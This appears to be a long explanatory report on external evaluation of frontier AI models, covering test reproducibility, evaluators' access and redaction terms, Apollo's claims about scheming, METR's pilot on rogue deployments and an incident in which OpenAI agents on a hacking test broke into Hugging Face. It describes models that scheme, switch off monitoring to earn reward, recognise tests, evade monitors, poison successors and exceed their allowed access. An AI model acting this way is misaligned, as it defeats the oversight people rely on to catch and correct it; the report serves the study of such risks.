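In the hacking example, Evaluator A could send Evaluator B the code for the test. B should then get a score close to 20 from the same model. B could then replace only the solver with one that lets the model run code, and see how much the score rises. If the evaluators still disagreed, they could compare their logs puzzle by puzzle. They might find that the model got some of the passwords from a file that someone left behind by mistake. An auditor could check the same logs months later without rerunning the test.

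Evaluators using Inspect still have to choose appropriate settings, and the software can't hold everything constant. The model's host might change how it runs the model between two tests. Answers can also vary even when evaluators set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The International Network recommends using established software such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, partly because evaluators who write their own are more likely to introduce errors.

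### What the Network's joint tests found

Members of the Network have also run tests together to find out how much these choices matter. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A later exercise tested AI agents. The Network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The models tested were therefore much weaker than those of late 2026, but the lessons about method are still useful.

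In the cybersecurity part of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on 40 professional-level hacking tasks and 79 others that proved much easier. The models attempted each task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of tasks mattered most, and most of the other changes made surprisingly little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit barely helped. Raising the temperature hurt one model's performance but not the other's.

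Evaluators still can't ignore tools and budgets. The agents' tools for running Python and system commands can do many of the same jobs, so a model that lost one could often use the other. One model ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder tasks, but it had been using them unproductively and continued to do so when given more, which helps explain the weaker effect of extra tokens. The large gains UK AISI found between 10 million and 100 million tokens came from a different evaluation, so the effect of a budget seems to depend on the model and the task.

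The number of attempts mattered. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other did so on 39. Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds would therefore give a much higher score than averaging over all attempts.

Scoring was a bigger problem in the other part of the exercise, which Singapore led. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Human annotators and two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. One AI judge disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for going along with part of the request, but some of the AI judges passed it because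 it hadn't finished. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, although both were stricter in Mandarin. Seah and colleagues caution that the sample was small and that the annotators also disagreed about some cases.

### One test, run twice

Public institutes in Singapore and South Korea later tested reproducibility more directly in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). Their results matter beyond the two institutes because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. The institutes designed 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six each, in which an agent had to complete a job without leaking private information. In one, the agent had to send another company a meeting summary without revealing that its own side was considering a lawsuit.

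Both institutes ran all 12 scenarios on the same three models, ten times each, with the same criteria and the same AI judge. But each built its own testing system. Korea used Inspect and Singapore used in-house software. These were the results on the six scenarios that Singapore designed, with 60 runs per model at each institute:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's system | Fully correct, Korea's system | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's system | Fully correct and safe, Korea's system |
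|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 42% | 17% | 15% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 58% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 43% | 23% | 27% |

Model B was the best of the three at completing these jobs in Singapore's system and the worst in Korea's. If the runs are independent, a gap as large as the one between 58 and 35 per cent would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. However, both institutes found Model B the safest on these scenarios, with 100 per cent of its runs fully safe in Singapore's system and 98 per cent in Korea's. A reader could therefore trust the safety finding more than the correctness ranking.

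The study can't show what caused the gap, because the two systems differed in several ways. In both, an AI model played the user, but Singapore's agent talked to this user directly, while Korea's had to call it as a tool. The institutes also set different limits on run length, and Singapore simulated some services that Korea used live. To find the cause, the institutes would have to change these features one at a time.

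Baek and colleagues got better results from AI judges than the earlier exercise had. They gave the judge 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no questions for each scenario. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it contained sensitive information. People who checked a sample of the judge's decisions agreed with 99 per cent of those from Singapore and 96 per cent of those from Korea. The tasks and languages differed from those in the earlier exercise, so the narrow questions may not explain all of the improvement.

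Some of the remaining disagreements were about what counts as a pass. One agent had to summarise a set of software problems and remove any secrets, but it read only the titles. The judge passed it on safety because no secrets leaked. A human reviewer thought the test didn't apply, since the agent had never seen the secrets. Because an incompetent agent could otherwise look careful, the institutes excluded such cases from their safety scores and reported how often they occurred.

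They also scored correctness separately from safety. In one scenario, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded confidential details of the supplier. In Singapore's system, two of the models met every criterion for correctness in all ten runs, but neither was fully safe in any run, so checking correctness alone would have missed the safety failures.

### Who uses the guidance, and who endorses it

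The Frontier Model Forum describes practices that its members use or have considered, and states that they are not prescribed standards, so membership doesn't show that a company follows any particular practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or provide more evidence for them, but this doesn't commit OpenAI to the Forum's procedures.

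OpenAI states in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it has applied its playbook's principles in testing with UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. This is OpenAI's own account, and taking part in those tests doesn't mean that either institute endorses the playbook. The same applies to METR and Apollo, which have used OpenAI's offer of access to its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. The International Network's guide cites 27 works, including several by UK AISI and METR, but not OpenAI's playbook or the Forum's report.

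The guide has the backing of public institutes, through the Network that published it and Canada's institute, which describes its own reporting advice as consistent with it. But neither the guide nor UK AISI's announcement names an outside evaluator that has adopted it. The evidence that people use Inspect is clearer, since Korea's institute ran its half of the joint test on it and METR has moved its own evaluations to it. But evaluators can use Inspect without following the Network's other advice, so a report that mentions it still needs to disclose the prompts, tools, limits and scoring.

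## The conditions evaluators set for their own work

Sound methods are little use to an evaluator who gets too few days with a model or needs the developer's permission to publish. Developers usually have more bargaining power over these terms, and NPR described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. In September and October 2026, evaluators published terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum set minimum conditions for working inside a developer, Apollo Research proposed organising the work around the developer's safety claims, and METR set out its approach to transparency. These terms bind a developer only if it signs an agreement that includes them.

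### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum grew out of the small group of organisations that test frontier models. The speakers for its launch event included people from METR, SecureBio, AVERI, the research organisation RAND, and Transluce, a non-profit AI research group. The invitation promised a new standard for independent evaluations.

The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets terms for carrying out an evaluation. The Forum names three evaluators as early adopters: Transluce, for a mental health evaluation; METR, for the report on its pilot at four companies; and SecureBio, in its published principles for AI work.

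An evaluator can adopt a standard, but only the developer can grant what it requires. SecureBio, for example, had four days with OpenAI's Astra, far fewer than the 20 in AEF-1. SecureBio could have refused the work, but then it would not have tested the model before release.

### Five conditions for working inside a developer

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other company heads called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18, welcomed the idea and listed what would make it credible. The letter asks every frontier company to embed outside evaluators, who would examine its models, any serious incidents, and how it trains, deploys and oversees its systems.

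Suppose a third of what a developer's AI agents do never reaches the program meant to monitor them. The letter's five conditions affect whether evaluators working inside the developer could discover this, and whether anyone else would hear about it.

Evaluators must be independent, so no frontier company may own or govern their organisation, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. They may accept an ordinary fee, but not a bonus for a clean report. They keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce any conflicts of interest. Without these rules, a firm that earned millions from a separate partnership with the developer would have a financial incentive to describe the monitoring gap as minor.

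The letter doesn't define "significant", which soon mattered when Accenture became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A partnership that both companies promote publicly is hard to call insignificant, although Anthropic could argue that it is small for a company of Accenture's size.

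The letter also calls for developers to bring in several organisations, each with deep expertise in the risk it examines. One team might think the monitoring gap dangerous, while another checks which agents it affected and decides it was harmless. The evaluators should be free to publish such disagreements, including those with the company's employees. Using several evaluators makes it harder for a developer to rely on one sympathetic firm, but under the letter's proposal the developer still chooses all of them.

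Its rules on transparency are more detailed. Evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under, and developers should limit the scope of confidentiality agreements. Evaluators should also be able to speak promptly to the company's board, without managers filtering what they say. The public should get the evidence as well as the findings. The company may ask for redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety, and its time to do so is limited. In the example, it could remove details that would help an attacker exploit the gap, but the risk of worrying investors would not justify removing the gap from the report.

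A developer that dislikes a finding might sue the evaluators or get their funding cut. The letter calls for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even after an unflattering report. It doesn't expressly mention loss of access, although revoking access is the easiest way to punish an evaluator.

Finally, evaluators should get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other outsiders. They should be able to use the systems, data, tools and offices available to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and to talk candidly with relevant employees one to one. Tying access to what employees get means nobody has to rewrite the agreement whenever the company builds a new internal tool. It works less well at a company that withholds information from its own risk team. If only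 the engineers can read the monitoring program's raw records, managers might claim that equal treatment means the evaluators can't read them either.

More than 100 people signed the letter in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Yejin Choi and Arvind Narayanan. Signatories from organisations that assess AI include Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of Transluce; Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence; Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio; and Charles Foster of METR. Miles Brundage of AVERI and a co-founder of the insurer AIUC also signed.

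### Apollo's method: state a claim, then try to break it

The letter covers the terms of the work but gives evaluators little guidance on what to examine first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published twelve days later, proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo limits the principles to the risk that people could lose control of a model that schemes, meaning it covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Apollo borrows many of the principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

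According to Apollo, the value of embedded evaluations depends on whether evaluators have the access they need, whether they have enough resources, and whether their findings influence development decisions. A developer could meet the first two conditions and still ignore the findings.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published a day later, lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling it or its successors.

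1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while employees were using it inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about doing it, someone would detect that reasoning.

An evaluator would need different evidence for each claim. To test the claim about training, the evaluator must read the training records. Suppose the developer trained the model on coding tasks, and the automatic scorer gave full marks to any program that worked. If the model sometimes switched off a monitoring tool that was slowing it down and still got full marks, training rewarded subversion even if the developer didn't intend it. The evaluator might find this by searching the records for high-scoring attempts that changed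 a safety setting, but would be unlikely to discover it by questioning the finished model.

The claim about evaluations is easier to disprove than to confirm, because a model that behaves well may have recognised that it was being tested, as GPT-5.5 often seemed to. "Strong" also needs a definition, or the developer and the evaluator could keep disagreeing about whether the tests were hard enough.

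The claim about internal use avoids the problem of artificial tests because it concerns what the model did in its real work, but the volume of that work makes the claim hard to check. If the developer's agents complete a million tasks and the model attempts subversion in ten of them, an evaluator who reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random has only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of the ten. To have a 95 per cent chance, the evaluator would have to read about 260,000.

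Nobody can read that many, so the evaluator has to rely on automatic monitoring. The claim about internal use then depends on the claim about detection, because a clean record proves very little if the monitoring program would miss an attempt. To check the program, the evaluator could hide 50 transcripts containing subversive reasoning among ordinary ones and count how many it flags. If it flags 46, it catches about 92 per cent of examples like those, though a real model might express its reasoning less plainly than the person who wrote the examples. METR's *Featured Research* lists early results from a related prototype, which measures how well monitors catch agents doing side tasks and how well the agents get past them.

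The advantage of this design is that developers must make specific claims that an evaluator can disprove. For example, a single attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that "the model never attempted subversion during internal use", whereas a company that says only that it takes scheming seriously gives an evaluator nothing to test. Apollo's list also stops a developer from choosing four easier claims. But the list is narrow, and Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point. A developer could prove all four claims and still have weights that are easy to steal, or a model that helps a customer make a biological weapon.

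Apollo is to assess the claims inside OpenAI under an agreement signed in November 2026, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### METR's rule on redactions

METR published its approach to risk assessment on October 14, 2026. In it, METR asks for the right to disclose whether the company made redactions and whether any of METR's findings depend significantly on what the company removed, because readers of a redacted report can't tell on their own whether the missing material mattered. METR has also proposed a way to investigate incidents. According to Tom's Guide, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

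*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is one of two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The reviewers worked under terms agreed before Anthropic announced its plans for embedded evaluators. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but changed none of their conclusions.

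The disclosure is reassuring about that review, but no disclosure in a published review can reveal the damage a veto can do by keeping other reviews unpublished. If a developer commissioned five reviews and vetoed the two harshest, the public would see three mild ones, each with a truthful statement that the company had removed nothing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, followed the October approach. METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but the redaction statement mentions no veto. In the review, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but disagreed with the company in thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated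 AI research.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that METR attributed about 80 per cent of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure from the assessment, including most of the evidence METR found convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement much more than it would like.

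The October rule worked here, because readers know not to treat the published evidence as the whole case for the 80 per cent figure, but they still can't check the figure. The Forum's letter might not have helped either, since a developer could plausibly claim that the details of how it speeds up research are critical intellectual property, and the letter doesn't say who would settle a dispute over that claim. A second evaluator who saw the same evidence would be more useful to readers, and the letter's call for several evaluators could lead to one.

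Still, METR's disclosures have become clearer over the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot report that the Forum counts as an early use of AEF-1. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves in the report. METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called that judgement subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

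METR doesn't need any of these terms when it tests a model that anyone can download. It lists its past evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement, so no company could redact them. But downloading a model doesn't reveal how its developer trained it or uses it internally, which is what embedded evaluators are there to find out.

### Where the terms agree and where they differ

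| | The Forum's letter | Apollo | METR's November review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders assess | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguards | Claims that models do not scheme, and that someone would notice if they did | One section of the company's own risk report |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Deep and lasting | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
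| Money | No payment that depends on findings, and no other significant business | Staff with a financial interest in the company stay out of the evaluation | No payment for the work |
| Redactions | Only for listed reasons, and within a time limit | Not part of the four claims | Any non-public information, but METR may disclose that redactions happened and whether they matter |

The letter, METR and Apollo Research all expect outside evaluators to have far more access than customers do and to publish their conclusions. The letter is the strictest about redactions. In November, METR accepted broader redaction rights than the letter would allow, even though one of its staff had signed the letter, which suggests how much evaluators still have to concede to get access. METR is stricter than the letter about money, because the letter would let an evaluator charge a fee. Apollo Research addresses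 a conflict of interest that the letter covers only in general terms. An evaluator that no frontier company owns may still employ a researcher who holds shares in the company being evaluated, and Apollo's rules keep that researcher off the evaluation.

The letter doesn't specify how often evaluators should report, so they and the developer could agree on one report a year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The assessments would begin with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. If the monitoring gap in the earlier example opened in January, a quarterly report could reveal it by the spring.

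GovAI also asks for clear escalation mechanisms, so that evaluators know whom to tell about an urgent problem and what should follow. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators can take their concerns to the board but can't delay a release, so a developer could meet all five conditions and still release a model the day after reading a highly critical report.

The letter has no pass mark either. METR's November review used a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, which is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. This let METR hold Anthropic to its own commitment, but another developer could set a higher threshold and get a better review for the same rate of progress. Apollo's claim that subversion never happened during internal use comes closest to a shared pass mark, since a single attempt would disprove it at any company.

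Better terms also can't fix flaws in the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the GovAI paper, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Employee-level access partly addresses Mallen's concern, because it lets an evaluator study what the model did in real work. It helps less with Reuel's, because the internal systems are among the most complex.

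### Should evaluators write their own rules?

Evaluators know from experience where developers can obstruct them, and someone without that experience might not think to ask for unfiltered communication with the board. But they would also benefit from the rules they propose. Requiring several evaluators at every frontier company would create a lot of work for a small field. Funding that continues after an unflattering report would protect evaluators' income as well as the public. A ban on other significant business with the developer would exclude many large consulting firms and favour specialist non-profits, some of whose leaders signed the letter.

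This last ban is reasonable even if it suits the people proposing it. The ISO rules for certifiers and US law on accountants contain similar bans, and neither was designed to help METR or Transluce compete with Accenture.

The omissions are more worrying, and the missing rules would all place some burden on evaluators. The letter calls for deep technical expertise but, unlike the ISO rules, doesn't specify who would check it. It has no penalty for an evaluator who does careless work or misses something obvious. It would shield evaluators from retaliation when they choose "reasonable" methods, but doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable. It also doesn't explain how the Forum is run or funded, though it calls for evaluators to disclose their own conflicts of interest.

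Agreement among the texts is also weaker support than it appears, because some of the same people were involved in them. Stephen Casper and Markus Anderljung signed the letter and co-wrote the GovAI paper. Steinhardt and Nedungadi signed the letter and spoke at the Forum's launch. The academics who signed the letter are a better check, since many of them don't evaluate models for a living.

The letter calls for conditions like these to become standard, codified and enforced, and does not ask for evaluators to stay in charge of the rules. It presents embedded evaluations as an addition to public transparency and to wider access for independent researchers. In its early years, METR took a similar view of its own role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that METR's priority was the science of evaluation, and that it aimed to develop protocols that a government, a company's own staff or another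 third party could use. A regulator could likewise adopt the letter's conditions and add the checks on evaluators that the letter leaves out.

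## METR's 2026 pilot assessment at four companies

METR tried out a common procedure at four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, before evaluators published the terms they wanted. It published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models, and in August 2026 it investigated an incident at OpenAI. The companies' control over the questions, the evidence and the published text differed each time.

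### How the pilot worked

METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means (what the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

1. **Agreements.** METR agreed terms with each company. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on the negotiations.

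2. **Access.** Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

3. **Private reports.** METR wrote a separate report for each company.

4. **Approval of evidence.** Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

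5. **Courtesy draft.** A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report. It told them this was a notice and not a request for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information after they commented.

6. **Publication.** METR published the report on May 19. No company had the right to approve it.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR assessed risk but did not grade the companies, and it had no pass mark for doing so.

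### Assessing companies at intervals

Outside assessments usually examine a single model when it is released. Testing at that point works for risks to customers, but it can miss risks inside the company. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, has it write much of the company's code, and releases it in May. By the time outsiders test it in late April, the model has been working on the company's systems for months. If the developer never releases the model, outsiders may never test it.

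METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for these risks. Product launches also don't have to wait for assessments done at set intervals, so companies have one less reason to give evaluators only a few days.

However, the results go out of date quickly. METR published them nine weeks after its assessment window closed, and it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The quarterly reports that GovAI recommends would leave much shorter gaps.

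Brundage and colleagues had argued in January that auditors should examine the whole company, but the pilot did this for only one kind of risk and did not cover misuse.

Using one procedure for four competitors also meant that METR held secrets from all of them at once. METR described its confidentiality rules in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. Staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It warns staff that they could reveal something through a calendar entry on a meeting-room display or by confirming that METR does not have access to a model.

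### The option to leave silently

A company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. Since METR wrote the private reports before asking for approval, a company could have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn. More companies may therefore have started the pilot than the four listed as participants.

The option to withdraw could affect the report even if no company used it. Suppose a company wants METR to remove an embarrassing detail that is relevant to the risk. If METR refuses, the company can leave and take all its evidence with it, so METR has to either remove the detail or risk losing roughly a quarter of the project.

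METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both its decision to offer the exit and how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Any auditor should leave out claims it can't defend, but METR made these decisions while it needed the companies' goodwill, and readers can't see the claims it dropped.

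The exit option is defensible because participation was voluntary and the process had no established template, so companies might have refused to join if they couldn't leave. In return, METR got more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Some of its previous agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

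METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. One improvement would be to let companies leave but publish how many left and at what stage. Readers would then know whether the participants were all the companies that started or only those comfortable with what METR found.

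### What readers can infer from the pilot

The companies' approval covered the evidence and not the conclusions, so readers can treat the overall finding as METR's own. METR also said it had noted every important redaction, but this helps readers only if they trust its judgement of what was important.

A company's control over what evidence METR can publish can make a sound conclusion look weak. Suppose METR bases a finding on ten incidents at one company, and the company allows it to describe only three. METR can still publish the finding, but a sceptical reader may think it rests on little evidence.

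Readers can't use the report to rank the companies, because a general statement about agents at four companies could hide large differences between one company and another. Readers also can't take the absence of criticism as a good sign, because METR left some criticisms out.

Deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study of the company's research speed-up showed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and worsen the risks by showing other developers how to go faster. His safety argument is plausible, but it supports the same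 redactions as Anthropic's commercial interests.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for more openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She says people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She also thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make structured claims about this that an outsider could prove or disprove. If she is right, an exercise like the pilot, in which the assessor chooses the questions and gathers its own evidence, has to come before audits with a fixed list of requirements.

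### Reviewing a case the developer wrote

Anthropic's risk reports are a partial exception, because they contain specific claims about its models. METR reviews them for flaws in the argument. This gives the reviewer something definite to check, but the developer chooses which arguments to make.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how such a review works. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR received the full report and a version with Anthropic's proposed redactions. It judged whether the evidence was clear, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether it agreed with each major claim.

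METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that had to be true for METR's assessment to hold. For example, Anthropic had to say whether it had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and whether METR was seeing the model's full reasoning instead of a summary. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

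METR then arranged to interview employees who had not seen their company's answers, so it could follow up on any differences. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one employee and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview can't rule out many problems, but the method takes little effort and other evaluators could easily copy it.

The checklist led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down while keeping the intention. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

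Anthropic addressed many of METR's other objections. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. The overall conclusion stayed the same, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

METR also reviewed the redactions, considering their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It accepted them but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about how its models differed, and Anthropic added some details. Readers of that report therefore got an outside opinion on the redactions, which is more informative than the pilot's general statement.

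### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Later reviews were more critical. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak, and said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

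The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which METR examines in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have had a unanimous result consistent with a very high risk.

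Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not those who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, and recommended a larger survey with neutral phrasing and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent.

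METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, namely its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Relying on that evidence is reasonable for a released model. But a model that only a company's own staff use has no public record to make up for a weak report, so the assessor needs the kind of internal access METR had in the pilot.

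Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but did not, and it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so METR could have told people the review existed even if Anthropic had blocked its publication. If a company had left the pilot silently, the public would not have known.

METR's reviews have so far depended heavily on documents and data that Anthropic agreed to share. That may change, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's.

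### Investigating after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own investigation continued. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists them as Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working as a METR contractor.

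The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. In early drafts, METR questioned how OpenAI had selected the data and pointed out that some was missing. In response, OpenAI invited the team back twice, which brought the total to six days, and the number of agent transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test contributed to the agents' behaviour. That is a fair question, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans for fixing the problem, both of which would matter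 to anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI afterwards.

The Decoder lists what METR thinks investigators need for a thorough inquiry. The team at OpenAI got only some of it.

| What a thorough inquiry needs | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
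| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. It needed the credits to have AI agents analyse the transcripts, many of which were too long for people to read in the time available. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as had some of the agents in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. An investigator with its own budget could have checked the analysis with another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave its systems.

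OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents had affected its decisions about drafting and redactions.

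OpenAI published its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that report before publication, and the agreed scope did not include checking it. The METR team's presence at OpenAI therefore does not show that outsiders verified the company's account.

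## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Evaluators already working inside the company might notice such problems sooner. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay committing the company to host such evaluators. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes the essay's appeal to the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise the same day. Anthropic gave METR wide access in October, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

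### Why look before a model is finished

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 29, 2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough.

Some of the most severe risks may arise while only the company is using the model. Apollo's examples are a model that starts a rogue deployment inside the company and one that tries to poison its successor. METR based its pilot at four companies on the same argument.

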